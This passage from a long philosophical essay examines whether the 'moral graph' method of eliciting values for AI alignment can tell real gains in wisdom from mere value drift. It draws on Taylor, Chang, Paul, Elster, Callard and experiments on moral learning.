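| What was wrong with the old value | It contained a mistake or confusion | Nothing, but other values matter too |
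| What happens to the old value | The person drops the mistaken part | It remains as a part of the new value |
| How many values it takes | Two | At least three |
| What would refute the claim | There was no mistake | The new value doesn't explain the weights |

A man who prides himself on being blunt might realize that he has been confusing harshness with truthfulness, and come to care about honesty instead. Later he might learn to care about respect, which helps him judge when to put tact before honesty. The graph would show Bluntness → Honesty → Respect, with the same kind of arrow whether he has outgrown the earlier value or still needs it. He should give up the harshness for good, but he still needs honesty whenever a friend wants his real opinion.

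This could affect an AI system that looks up only the winning card. Klingefjord and colleagues illustrate honesty with cards that list things like phrasings a listener could misread and doubts about one's methods. If the Respect card doesn't repeat these, the system will learn that honesty matters for respect but not how to be honest.

On Chang's account, honesty is part of the comprehensive value of respect if being honest is one of the things that make someone respectful. She never claims that a comprehensive value makes its parts unnecessary. She wants to explain what makes a decision correct, not how people learn, and she notes that people can reach the correct decision without thinking of the comprehensive value. Someone who already balances honesty and tact well might therefore gain little by adopting respect as a value.

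Balancing is also hard to judge from a single pair of cards. A participant who reads about someone moving from honesty to respect can't tell whether respect also takes proper account of tact. Even if the graph contains a second arrow from tact to respect, each arrow could come from a separate correction that had nothing to do with the conflict between honesty and tact.

If you only want to know which value to use in a context, you may not need to know why it is wiser. When the reason does matter, it would be easy to record, because GPT-4 already writes notes on what each transition clarified, and participants could say whether the narrator had corrected the old value or learned when to apply it.

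### Where the account could fail

Taylor's argument assumes that there is something for values to be right or wrong about. Many philosophers deny this because the universe that science describes contains no intrinsic worth, and they conclude that people project their values onto it. Taylor replies that nobody can deliberate or make sense of their own life without strong evaluation, and asks why a theory modeled on physics should overrule our clearest understanding of ourselves. His reply gives us good reason to think that we can't stop treating some values as better than others, but weaker reason to think that some really are better, since an assumption can be unavoidable and still false.

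The argument also needs common ground. Taylor concedes that some cultures may be too far apart for it to work. His example is human sacrifice among the Aztecs, a practice whose place in their lives we hardly understand. The trial avoided the problem by recruiting only Americans.

Changes in personal values often fail Taylor's requirement that the reverse change not look equally good. One participant told the chatbot that when she thought she was pregnant in college, she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. She later "matured" in her faith and stopped being pro-choice. A woman who changed her mind in the opposite direction could just as sincerely say she had followed a rule out of fear until she began to think about the people it affected.

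The story about discipline and curiosity is just as easy to reverse. In the reversed version, the narrator takes up the violin, chess and Japanese, and drops each one as soon as it gets difficult. Then she meets a friend who practices scales every morning, and discovers how satisfying it is to persist. If readers judge that both narrators became wiser, they may be right, because each narrator found what she or he lacked. But then the improvement depends on the person, and an arrow from one value to the other is misleading.

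An improvement can also involve losses. Calhoun observes that Taylor says much less about epistemic losses than about gains, even though Taylor's history seems to imply such losses. For example, the rationalism that began with Descartes may have brought clarity but weakened people's ability to appreciate ambiguity. Taylor himself thinks that in gaining universal human rights, we almost certainly lost some goods that belonged to more closed ways of life. Someone who gives up discipline for curiosity might become more enthusiastic but less reliable. Participants have to weigh such gains and losses in their heads, and we can't tell from their answers what they gave up.

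### Is a gain in understanding compatible with relativism?

Taylor hopes that his arguments can sometimes bridge outlooks that are incommensurable. He uses the word for outlooks whose concepts don't translate into each other and which disagree about what would test them. (In value theory it usually means that two things lack a common unit of measurement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains, one of them can still be better than the other.)

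Levy's *Charles Taylor on overcoming incommensurability* argues that Taylor fails to escape relativism. Levy finds two main arguments in Taylor's work. The first appeals to constants of the human condition, such as the link between understanding something and being able to use it. Levy grants that this argument may work for Taylor's own example but denies that it generalizes. The second appeals to transitions, but Levy objects that all of Taylor's evidence is compatible with thoroughgoing relativism. He adds that even if both arguments worked, they would not show that it is irrational to keep rejecting the practice they vindicate.

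A relativist would explain a wisdom upgrade as a change in the standards people judge by. People who have moved from discipline to curiosity now judge by the standards of curiosity, so they think they have improved, as would people who moved the other way. A relativist could also explain the broad agreement among 500 Americans, since people in the same country share many of their standards.

Levy's point about irrationality also applies to the example. A father hears the case for curiosity, understands it and still prefers discipline, because he thinks his son will have to do a lot of boring work in life. He has not contradicted himself or ignored a fact.

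Taylor can concede part of this, because he never claims to refute relativism in general. He writes that nothing guarantees in advance that it is false, and that we have to try arguments case by case. He can also answer that being compatible with the evidence does little to support relativism, since a determined skeptic can reconcile almost any evidence with it. It matters more which view explains the evidence well. If people judged only by the standards of the position they had reached, it would be a coincidence that the losing side so often had trouble by its own standards. The Aristotelians were puzzled by cannonballs before anyone introduced them to the concept of inertia, and Pete was miserable before the social worker arrived.

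Taylor doesn't need to call the father irrational. If he has a reason that the argument for curiosity has not addressed, he is right to hold out, and the discussion should turn to the subject of boring work. But he would be going against his own view of what matters if he agreed that he had cared about discipline only for the sake of achievement, agreed that curiosity served it better for his son, and still, without giving a reason, refused to change his mind.

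I think this reply works, but it narrows what a transition argument can prove.

It succeeds only where people who hold the old value can recognize the failure by their own standards. Levy's objection is therefore most serious for disagreements between distant cultures, and less serious for those between American parents about homework.

### Can a stranger judge someone else's change?

Taylor addresses his arguments to the person who holds the old value. When a change of values clears up a confusion, the change consists of that person recognizing the confusion. Participants in the trial instead judged an invented narrator, and many may never have held the old value themselves.

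Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants could evaluate moral reasoning "without having lived through it themselves". This is plausible in one sense, because a reader can see that if someone valued discipline only for the sense of achievement, and curiosity provides more of it, then moving to curiosity is a gain. This is like checking that an argument is valid, which doesn't require knowing whether its premises are true. But the premises here concern what discipline means to the people who live by it. GPT-4 wrote the story so that they were true of the narrator, and they may not be true of anyone else, even if readers agree that the narrator's change was a gain.

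The social worker who talks to Pete is also an outsider, but she knows him. Unlike an invented narrator, who always accepts the interpretation, Pete can tell her that she has misunderstood. She then has to consider whether he is being stubborn or she is wrong.

Strangers are in a better position to judge balancing. To test whether respect settles conflicts between honesty and tact, you can think of new situations, as with the friend's novel, and see whether it gives sensible answers. This doesn't require having lived by any of the three values in a particular way, and a stranger may even do it better than someone who is proud of being honest. But participants would need to see several situations and the cards for all three values, which a single story about one person's change doesn't provide.

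For corrections, the most relevant votes would come from people whose card expresses the old value. The software already has the data to identify them, so it could count their answers separately and show whether they agree with everyone else's. Klingefjord and colleagues also hope to replace the generated stories with real ones from users' conversations. The participant who changed her mind about abortion had already told the chatbot such a story, but her card, "Religious Adherence", describes only the value she ended up with.

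## Can a person tell from the inside that a change of values was learning?

Someone whose values have changed knows things that a reader of her transition story can't, such as what it was like to live by the old value and what was happening in the weeks when she gave it up. She seems the natural judge of whether she learned anything. Meaning Labs gives her that role in an outline of moral learning that, like the moral graph, draws on Chang and Taylor. In the outline, a person finds her values inadequate in a hard situation, works through the emotions this causes, and arrives at new values that she recognizes "as upgrades". Meaning Labs presents this as an idealized model and doesn't explain how she tells an upgrade from a change she merely likes.

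People who believe they have learned something usually offer one or more of these reasons:

- The new value explains why the old one seemed right.
- The change cleared up a confusion, or made them admit something they had been ignoring.
- They would not go back.
- They still stand by the change now that they know what caused it.
- It came from dealing with the matter itself, and not from pressure or exhaustion.

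The first two come from Taylor's transition arguments. All five sound sensible, so they need testing on people who could give the same reasons without having learned anything.

### A convert and a deconvert

Ruth joined a church at 40, Simon left the same church at 40, and both say they became wiser. Ruth grew up without religion and started going to church with a neighbor while nursing her dying mother. She says she used to mistake being busy for having a purpose. Simon grew up in the church, and he says he used to mistake fear of disapproval for conscience.

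Ruth and Simon can each explain why their old value seemed right, and each can explain the other's change too. Ruth thinks Simon only ever knew the rules of the church, and Simon thinks Ruth was grieving and needed company. For a change to count as learning, Taylor requires that no equally plausible account make the reverse change look like a gain. Ruth can't check this by examining her own life, because the rival account is Simon's.

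Such explanations are also easy to come up with, since "I was naive" and "I was afraid" fit almost any value that someone has dropped. An explanation is more convincing if it accounts for trouble the person had before the change. Suppose that Simon, at 25, kept confessing to things he hadn't done, in case he had forgotten a sin. The idea that he confused fear with conscience then explains something that puzzled him at the time. If he had no such trouble, he may have invented the confusion afterwards. An old diary or an old friend would help, since otherwise the only evidence of what Simon was like at 25 is his own memory.

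Clearing up a confusion is better evidence, but it establishes less than people think. Fear of disapproval is different from conscience, and being busy is different from having a purpose. Ruth and Simon could each accept the other's point without changing their minds about the church. Simon, for example, could have lost his fear of disapproval and kept his faith. The two lessons are compatible, so Ruth and Simon may both have learned something, but neither lesson settles their disagreement about whether a wise person joins or leaves.

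A person whose values have changed may feel that they have cleared something up. Taylor compares this to taking a careful second look at something surprising, and he concedes that this kind of confidence is often intuitive and inarticulate. But we have all taken thousands of second looks and then checked them by touching the object or asking someone else, so we have a long record to support our trust in them. Few people change their religion more than once or twice, and they have no equivalent of touching the object afterwards. Their feeling of having cleared something up may be just as strong as the confidence we get from a second look, but much less reliable.

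### "I'd never go back"

In *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that all your friends have become vampires who drink the blood of cows and chickens. They tell you that life now has a meaning it never had before, that they would never go back, and that you can't understand this until you join them. Paul finds it suspect to rely solely on their word, because they now have the preferences of vampires. She adds in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019) that the bite itself may have twisted their desires.

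Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you what something is like, which no description could have taught you, and also deeply changes what you care about. Her examples include fighting in a war, religious conversion and having a first child. Some parents find that life with a child is nothing like what they expected, but becoming a parent changes them so that they welcome it. They sincerely approve of the change, but the change itself helped produce their approval.

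Paul is mainly concerned with people who have to choose in advance, but one of her cases shows that the same weakness affects people looking back. In *Whose Preferences?* (2020), she discusses Mrs. Black, who does not want life-prolonging treatment if she ever stops recognizing her friends and family. Dementia brings her to that point, and she is now content and wants the treatment. Paul argues that Mrs. Black has no higher-order preference, held both before and after the change, that could settle which wish should count. Her contentment is as real as Ruth's, but whatever her doctors ought to do, it would be strange to say that dementia taught her how little recognizing her family matters.

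In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) examine the common standard of judging laws and policies by whether they make people better off in those people's own view. They conclude that this standard gives no unique answer for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy with whichever choice they make.

A small calculation shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose that 95% of people whose values improved would not go back, and neither would 90% of people whose values merely drifted. If you started out thinking that Ruth was equally likely to have learned or drifted, and she tells you that she would not go back, the probability that she learned becomes

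0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

If she tells you that she would go back, it becomes

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10) ≈ 33%

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever nearly everyone ends up content. Regret is then informative and contentment hardly matters.

Ruth now knows what it is like to belong to a congregation, and that part of a transformative experience is learning by Paul's own definition. But it is difficult to infer what matters from what belonging is like, because Ruth's standard for what matters has changed too.

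In *What's So Great About Experience?*, Kauppinen replies that Paul overrates what experiences are like. He thinks their value lies broadly in how pleasant they are, that people greatly overestimate how much their choices affect this, and that much more important goods are at stake. If he is right, the two selves may share some goods they can judge by. Ruth cared about friendship and keeping promises before she joined the church, and she still does. She can ask whether she has become a better friend, and the people around her can correct her answer. This doesn't help when the change is to give up one of the shared goods. If Ruth had come to think that friendship is a distraction from God, she could not use friendship to show her new self that she had improved.

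### Sour grapes

Learning what caused a change of values can be enough to destroy confidence in it. In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), calls a preference formed this way adaptive. He uses such preferences to argue against the utilitarian idea that a just society satisfies as many wants as possible. By that measure, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he will never get them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him.

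Clara wanted to be a solo violinist. After years of failed auditions, she no longer wants that, and she plays in a quartet with friends. In one version of her story, she has decided that soloists are vain. In another, she has discovered how much she loves hearing the others respond to her playing. In both versions, she is equally happy and says that she has matured.

We can tell the versions apart by asking how she would react if an orchestra offered her a solo tour. If soloists would stop seeming vain to her once she could be one, she is like the fox. If she would hesitate because she would miss the quartet, she has found something she values for its own sake. Failure came first in both versions, so an unflattering cause does not prove that a new value is mistaken. Failing may just have given her the free evenings in which she discovered quartets. To judge the new value, we need to know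 whether anything besides the failure now supports it.

A person can also give up a goal deliberately. If Clara admits that a solo career would have been wonderful and then trains herself to want it less, she isn't deceiving herself about soloists. Elster opens his chapter with a remark by S.-C. Kolm that the fox's verdict would be good Buddhism if it didn't depend on an illusion about the grapes. He also quotes La Fontaine's version of the fable, which ends by asking whether this wasn't better than complaining. Perhaps it was, but the fox didn't learn anything about how the grapes taste by ceasing to want them.

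Clara may predict her response to the offer wrongly because she may be unaware of her own motive. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on Elster's account, people adapt in this way unconsciously, in reaction to the pain of wanting what they can't have. She may sincerely predict that she would turn the tour down and then accept it when it is offered, so a real offer would be much better evidence than an imagined one.

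### Ten years on the job

Dev becomes a legal-aid lawyer at 24 because he believes most people will behave decently if someone trusts them. At 34 he believes people look after themselves. He can explain his old view (he was young) and name what he used to ignore (his clients often lied to him). He also has ten years of close experience of what he is judging, which the fox and most idealists lack.

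But people can draw opposite lessons from the same kind of experience. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) points out that some people come out of a war much kinder and more generous, while others come out harsher and more callous. Both groups could say they have seen what people are really like.

It also matters which people Dev has dealt with. He meets them during the worst weeks of their lives, when they have the most reason to lie, and he rarely hears from them once things improve. Ten years of this have made him an expert on people in trouble with the law, but he has generalized from them to everyone.

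People who admit what their old value led them to ignore should also check what their new one leads them to ignore. Dev now catches lies he used to miss, but a wiser value would also let him recognize kindness, such as that of a client who takes two buses to every hearing so that her brother won't have to face it alone. If he can explain her behavior only by assuming that she wants something, he has replaced one blind spot with another.

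Dev can check for exhaustion more easily than for bias. If his opinion of humanity improves after a month's leave, his earlier opinion was partly due to tiredness.

*Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, by the philosopher Agnes Callard (2017), mentions someone who can see that a job will make her jaded and cynical, and who will take it only if the good she can do outweighs that drawback. At 24, Dev would also have seen cynicism as a drawback. He now calls it realism, so the change in his values has also affected how he judges that change.

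### Working toward a value you only partly grasp

If the earlier self judges by the old standards and the later self by the new ones, there may be no rational way to move from the old standards to the new. Callard attributes a view like this to the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who argued that when a choice will change someone's core preferences, any verdict on it arbitrarily favors one of two personalities. Callard thinks this overlooks the many people who work at acquiring a value before they fully understand it, which she calls aspiration.

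Approving of a value is no substitute for this work, as *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) shows. Suppose Ruth has exactly three values: faith, family and work. If she asks whether faith is valuable, she will use her faith to answer. If she sets faith aside, she will find out what someone unlike her, who valued only family and work, ought to think. She can check whether her values fit together, but she can't step outside all of them to approve them one by one.

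The aspirant in Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), by contrast, knows that her appreciation of a value is defective and feels the need to improve it. For example, a student takes a music class because she suspects that she is missing something in symphonies. She pinches herself to stay awake, which a music lover wouldn't need to do, but she would be disappointed to get a good grade and still not care about music. She measures herself against the person she hopes to become, and she will have the full justification for her efforts only at the end.

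This partly answers Paul. The student's later approval is connected to her earlier self, who already felt that something was missing and went looking for it. If she kept a diary, she could compare what she was looking for with what she found.

However, Callard's account doesn't give a person a way to tell whether she has improved. In the 2017 article, Callard acknowledges that values can degenerate, then assumes that all the changes she discusses are for the better. Aspiration shows how learning a value can be rational, but a person could go through the same process and come to value something worthless.

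Leo, for example, has an inkling that his life could be bigger than it is. He joins a sales organization whose charismatic founder takes an interest in him. When Leo feels guilty about neglecting his sister, the founder tells him that the guilt is only his parents' voice in his head. Leo feels relieved. He can now explain his old values and wouldn't go back to them. Taylor's social worker helps Pete, the resentful eldest son, in much the same way. Callard notes that aspirants cannot confidently assess their own progress and submit to the judgment of others, which in Leo's case means the judgment of the founder.

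Callard describes a difference that could help Leo. An aspirant relies on a mentor less and less, like a child learning to ride a bicycle. Callard recalls that her own best teacher would listen intently and then often reply only, "Another sentence." Leo's mentor, by contrast, supplies the sentences for him. If Leo's new values start to fade after three months away from the organization, they depended on the founder.

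It would also help Leo to learn that the founder uses the same line about parents on every recruit. An interpretation that fits everyone is little evidence about Leo's relationship with his sister, so he should reconsider what he owes her. But standing by the change after hearing this proves little if the founder has warned him that jealous outsiders will call it manipulation. Leo has to consider seriously whether he was manipulated, and be willing to conclude that he was.

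Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, doubts that we need a special theory to explain how people acquire values. He used to hate running but liked being outdoors and clearing his mind. As running became easier, he found more to enjoy about it, and eventually he loved it for its own sake. He had ordinary, sufficient reasons at every stage, and he gained more of them over time. If this is how values usually change, people could check their changes one step at a time, without waiting to see whether the person they become approves.

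Checking each step would have helped Leo, who gave up on his sister for a reason he never examined, but it would not have stopped Dev. Each lie he uncovered was a fair reason to trust his next client slightly less, and after a few hundred steps he had stopped trusting anyone. Checking the steps will not reveal what the whole sequence left out, such as the clients he never heard from again.

Katsafanas also observes that all of Callard's aspirants have models to learn from. The music student can watch people who love music and see whether she would like to be one of them. Leo could similarly talk to people who left the organization, as well as those who stayed.

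### What a reader can check

The five reasons differ in how well they separate learning from drift, and in how much of them fits into a short story:

| Reason | Who can offer it without having learned | When it is good evidence | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| It explains the old value | Dev, Leo | It accounts for trouble the person already had | Whether the trouble comes before the change |
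| It clears up a confusion or admits something ignored | Leo, Dev | The old value depended on the mistake, and the new one has no similar blind spot | Whether the distinction is real |
| I would not go back | Almost anyone | Hardly ever, though regret would be a warning | Only that the narrator is content |
| I stand by it knowing the cause | Leo, if the founder prepared him | The value holds up when the cause is gone | Only causes that the writer mentions |
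| It came from contact with the matter | Dev | The contact was broad, and the view survives rest and distance | The setting, but rarely what came later |

The best evidence comes from changing the circumstances, by offering Clara the tour, sending Dev on leave or separating Leo from the founder. If the new value disappears along with the obstacle, the tiredness or the pressure, the change was probably drift. If the value remains, that counts in its favor, though habit can also preserve a bad value. Clearing up a confusion can show that someone learned a particular lesson, even when it doesn't settle whether the larger change was learning. Being unwilling to go back is mostly a sign that the person is satisfied with the new value.

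A reader who doesn't know the narrator is still well placed to judge whether a distinction makes sense, but the story about discipline and curiosity shows how little else they can judge. Its narrator was exhausted and uninspired before the change. This could be the trouble that a wiser value explains, or it could mean that the narrator gave up discipline because they were tired, as Dev gave up on people. It would help to know whether they returned to their routines after a good rest, but the story ends too early to show this, and because the narrator is invented, there is nothing more to find out.

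## How do people learn moral lessons from experience?

The moral graph assumes that people's values can improve as they live by them. Meaning Labs outlines this process in four steps. A person starts with a working set of values, which most people could not list. A difficult situation then exposes the limits of those values. A period of learning follows, often with the help of moral emotions. Finally, the person adopts replacement values that they recognize as better. The outline deliberately leaves out habits, biological drives and decisions that people have little choice about. Cognitive scientists have studied moral learning through experiments and simulations, and habits feature heavily in their findings.

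### Habit and planning

Suppose a father is strict about homework, and the homework gets done. He may learn that strictness leads to finished homework, and be strict whenever he wants homework finished. Or strictness may come to feel right because it worked, without any thought of what it is for. Cushman (2013) argues in *Action, Outcome, and Value* that both kinds of learning shape moral judgment. Computer scientists call the first model-based learning and the second model-free learning, but "planning" and "habit" are easier to remember.

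Someone who learns by habit keeps a running estimate of how good an action is and corrects it a little after each surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. In Cushman's example, a person expects 1.3, gets 2.0 and raises the estimate to 1.5, so α is about 0.29. An action with a high estimate then acts as a reward for whatever led to it, so a whole chain of actions can come to feel good even if the person doesn't know where it leads.

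A classic experiment distinguishes habit from planning. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, feed it until it loses interest in food, and put it back by the lever. A rat that plans would stop pressing, so continued pressing indicates habit. Rats stop under some conditions and keep pressing under others.

People show something similar when they pretend to hurt someone. Cushman and three colleagues asked participants to hit a plastic baby doll against a table, or to fire a heavy replica gun at the experimenter's face. Everyone knew no one would get hurt, but the participants' blood vessels still narrowed, a sign of aversion, and did so more than when participants watched someone else do the same things. Watching had no more effect than making similar harmless movements. If the thought of an injury had caused the reaction, watching should have caused it too, so the participants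 were probably reacting to the action itself.

This creates a difficulty for Klingefjord and colleagues, who don't count something as a value if it matters only as a means. Habit can make a means feel good in itself. The father may sincerely tell the chatbot that discipline is part of a good life, when it feels that way mainly because it got him through school 30 years ago. He isn't necessarily mistaken, since people often come to love things they first did for some other reason. But it's hard to tell from the interview whether he has good reason to hold the value or has just kept it after it stopped being useful.

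Habit alone also can't produce a wisdom upgrade, because a person needs some idea of what the old value was for to see that a new one clarifies or balances it. A father who has drifted from discipline to curiosity because evenings became more pleasant may be better off, but he hasn't yet understood anything about discipline.

### Learning how to decide

People also learn which way of making moral decisions to trust. Maier, Cheung and Lieder studied people who could either follow a moral rule or weigh costs and benefits. When a decision turned out better than expected, people became more likely to decide the same way again, and what they learned carried over to a real decision about donating money. *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* (Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this learning works by habit or by planning.

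In one experiment, 130 participants imagined working for a railroad. A runaway wagon full of pathogens and explosives is approaching a junction, and the participant has to send it left or right. The left track leads to a city's water reservoir, where an explosion would give about 100 people a disease that kills 2% of them. The right track, which the boss has ordered employees to treat as closed, has a colleague working on it. Moral rules favor going left, because they forbid killing the colleague or disobeying the order. Weighing the consequences favors going right, which risks one death instead of about two. Either choice could end with nobody hurt. Each participant decided 125 times, and in 30% of cases a computer error sent the wagon down the other track.

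These errors separate habit from planning. Suppose a participant has no expectations yet (all estimates are 0), a good outcome counts as 1, and α is 0.2. She weighs costs and benefits and sends the wagon towards her colleague. An error diverts it to the reservoir, where it stays intact. Her new estimates depend on how she learns:

| | Weighing costs and benefits | Following the rule |
|---|---|---|
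| Habit | 0.20 | 0 |
| Planning | 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06 | 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.14 |

A person who learns by habit credits the good outcome to the way she decided. A person who learns by planning concludes that the reservoir is safer than she thought, and that following the rule is the more reliable way to send the wagon there.

The participants used both habit and planning. When the wagon went where they sent it, they repeated their choice 90.2% of the time after a good outcome and 87.0% after a bad one. After an error, the outcome made almost no difference (88.6% and 88.7%), as you would expect if habit and planning had opposite effects. Tahmasebi and colleagues estimate that planning had an average weight of 45%, with large differences between individuals.

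Outcomes had a statistically significant but small effect, and participants mostly repeated their previous choice. The chance of a good outcome on each track also drifted at random, so anyone who came to trust rules had learned something that was only temporarily true of the wagons in the experiment. Tahmasebi and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may just have learned to prefer left or right. They doubt that this fully explains the results, because the learning that Maier, Cheung and Lieder observed carried over to different dilemmas.

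### Learning whose interests count

A person can become better at getting good outcomes without caring about anyone new. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model how people come to take others' interests into account. Their paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *Cognition* on moral learning, which Cushman, Kumar and Railton edited. In the model, a person judges a situation by

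(1 − γ) × own welfare + γ × the weighted sum of other people's welfare

where γ is how much she cares about others at all. The weights follow from a few principles, such as favoring relatives, favoring one's own group, returning favors or caring about everyone. This lets a child learn a lot from a few observations. If she sees her mother give up a weekend to help a cousin, she can infer that relatives matter to her mother, and predict how her mother would treat a cousin the child has never met.

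The child then has to set her own weights. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that people move towards the values of those they care about and also try to make their principles fit their feelings. For example, a father who regards gay people as outsiders learns that his son is gay. He now cares about his son more than his principles justify. He could resolve the conflict by caring more about people in general, but he could also redefine his group so that his son still belongs, or love his son less.

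In one set of simulations, 20 agents started out caring mainly about relatives and their own group. In each generation, some of them formed an attachment to another agent. When 25% formed attachments at random, impartial principles dominated after three generations. At 5%, very little changed. When agents mostly formed attachments to those they already dealt with, usually members of their own group, impartial principles took about ten generations to dominate even at 25%. Without the pressure to make principles fit feelings, hardly anything changed, however many agents formed attachments.

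This simulation shows that a few friendships across group lines could change a society's values, but it had no human participants, and the researchers chose how many attachments formed. The same pressure to make principles fit feelings can also narrow a person's concern. In another simulation, an agent with impartial values came to hate one member of another group, and it then gave more weight to its own group. Both agents made their principles consistent with their feelings, so consistency alone can't make a change an improvement.

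Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues took the idea partly from Campbell and Kumar, who describe how people revise a considered judgment when it conflicts with their gut reaction to a similar case. For example, a mother who resents her boss for checking on her every hour might notice that she does the same to her son.

Experiments with counterexamples give this some support. In two of them, people who strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle considered a dilemma in which an overwhelming majority think acting on it is wrong. (The best-known example is whether a surgeon may kill a healthy person to save five patients with the organs.) Afterwards the participants endorsed the principle less, and the change persisted. They could instead have resolved the conflict by keeping the principle and distrusting their reaction to the dilemma. Whether they learned something depends on whether the principle or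 the reaction was mistaken, which the experiments can't determine.

### How well the evidence fits the four steps

| Step | Closest evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A working set of values | People usually stick to one way of deciding | Whether they hold a value or have a habit |
| A situation exposes its limits | Bad outcomes and counterexamples change later judgments | Whether people revise their aims or only their methods |
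| A moral emotion helps them learn | People feel aversion even to pretend harm | Whether such feelings lead anyone to better values |
| The replacement feels better | None in these experiments | Whether people can tell that they have improved |

The experiments best support the claim that a bad result or a troubling case changes how people judge. They provide almost no evidence about whether people then feel that their new way of judging is better, which is the step that most resembles a wisdom judgment. After the wagon task, Tahmasebi and colleagues asked participants how morally right each choice was and whether earlier outcomes had influenced them, but not whether they had become better at deciding.

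Adding that question would be easy. The researchers know which track was safer at each point, so they could check whether the participants who felt they had improved were choosing the safer track more often. This would test only whether people can tell that they have become better at avoiding harm, but the theory behind the moral graph depends on at least that ability.

### What feedback does a moral learner get?

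Participants in the wagon experiment knew what counted as success, because nobody wants a colleague to die or a reservoir to be poisoned. What counts as success is less clear for a parent. Suppose the father enforces a homework routine for two months and his son still doesn't do the work. He has learned that discipline failed to motivate his son, and he could also learn from experience that appealing to curiosity works better. But he still wouldn't know whether to want a son who finishes his homework, one who loves learning or one who can tolerate boredom.

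The formula for habit has the same limitation. It corrects the estimate for an action by comparing it with how good the outcome was, but like planning, it takes the goodness of the outcome as given. Through either kind of learning, the father can find out that he is failing by his own measure, but not whether the measure is right.

In the experiments reported in *Neuro-computational mechanisms and individual biases in action-outcome learning under moral conflict* (2023), participants learned which choices earned them money and which gave electric shocks to another person. They kept track of the money and the shocks separately, and they differed substantially in how they weighed one against the other. A person can learn from experience exactly how many shocks a choice causes without learning how much money would justify them.

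A learner might also revise the measure itself according to what is rewarded. Spiteri, Maier and Lieder (2026), in *A computational theory of learning moral weights*, simulate agents that give someone's welfare more weight if considering it led to a better outcome than expected, and less if the outcome was worse. Such agents learn to care about strangers in markets that reward cooperation, but learn to stop caring where exploiting strangers is rewarded. An observer might call the first change moral progress and the second corruption, but the same learning rule produces both.

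Other people's approval is a different kind of feedback, but it has a similar weakness. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) told 2,671 participants across six studies that either 20% or 80% of people behaved in a certain way, and participants used this to update their beliefs about how people ought to behave. In the two experiments of *Moral decision making on the fly*, participants learned new moral rules from feedback that corrected their decisions. People could learn a cruel rule this way as easily as a kind one if the person correcting them believed in it.

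The philosopher Peter Railton addresses this problem in *Moral Learning* (2017), his paper in the *Cognition* issue. He writes, "Learning is a success term," so a theory of moral learning needs some idea of what success is. Railton avoids choosing between moral theories by using standards that most of them share. Moral thinking should be impartial, general, consistent and independent of special authority. It should also guide what people think and do, and take account of harm and benefit to everyone affected. The agents that learned to exploit strangers don't meet these standards. But discipline and curiosity can both meet them, so the father can't use them to choose between the two.

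Experience can still teach the father something about his aims. Railton draws on David Hume's idea that sympathy lets us feel something of what other people go through. Suppose the routine works and the boy does his homework every evening, but becomes withdrawn and miserable. The father has achieved what he set out to do, yet he can see that something is wrong, and he learns that he wanted more for his son than finished homework. This fits Meaning Labs' outline quite well, because through an emotion he notices what his working value left out. He can learn this only because he already cared whether his son was happy.

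The father must also notice that his son is miserable. UC Irvine's *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026), an announcement of a talk by the psychologist Falk Lieder, describes research finding that people who attend to how their past actions affected distant others give those others more consideration later, while people who attend mainly to effects on their own group become more tribal. Guided reflection on the most important consequences of a past decision reduces this bias and makes people more willing to help strangers.

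This matters for the moral graph because values cards also direct attention. A parent who follows the discipline card and one who follows the curiosity card will each tend to notice where their value succeeds and miss its drawbacks. Klingefjord and colleagues write that people's values improve partly because people notice aspects of situations they had not considered. But the value someone already holds makes some of those aspects harder to see. The chatbot could counter this by asking participants how living by their value has affected things not on their card.

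Feedback on upbringing is also slow and scarce. Participants in the wagon experiment saw 125 outcomes in a session that typically took 44 minutes. A parent may wait 20 years to see the adult their discipline helped to produce, and can never see how the same child would have turned out if raised differently.

### Does reading about an experience teach as much as having it?

Participants in the moral graph trial judged experiences they had only read about. People can learn from what happens to others. Most of those who fired the replica gun were Harvard undergraduates who had presumably never shot anyone, yet firing it seemed to be among the acts they disliked most. Cushman concludes that people can acquire such aversions by watching others or hearing what happened to them. In experiments that pair a signal with a painful shock, people who learned of the pairing only from others still start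 to sweat at the signal. When people watch someone else win a reward, their brains show the same kind of learning signal as when they win it themselves, but weaker.

These experiments involve simple associations, and learning that a value is inadequate takes more. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that people may need to feel a conflict between their principles and their feelings repeatedly before they change. They think a novel like *Uncle Tom's Cabin* might achieve this, because readers get to know someone they should disregard according to their principles. They did not test this idea. Even if they are right, a transition story is far too short to work the same way.

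A reader could also learn by taking someone's word. Harman (2019), in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, argues that testimony can give people moral knowledge. On this view, a new parent could learn that curiosity matters because a teacher with 30 years' experience tells her so. But she would be relying on what the teacher has seen, and the invented narrator who gave up discipline for astronomy has no real experience for a reader to rely on.

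People correct their views when experience surprises them. A father who tries to spark his son's curiosity may find that the boy watches videos about black holes all evening and still does no homework. When a writer invents the story and decides in advance that curiosity will work, the father's plan can't fail this way. A reader may still learn from the story by remembering her own failed routines, but then the evidence comes from her life.

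Klingefjord and colleagues hope to use real stories, with outcomes that nobody invented to fit a lesson. These stories would be much better evidence if they included parents who tried curiosity and went back to discipline.

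## Do ordinary people recognize wisdom?

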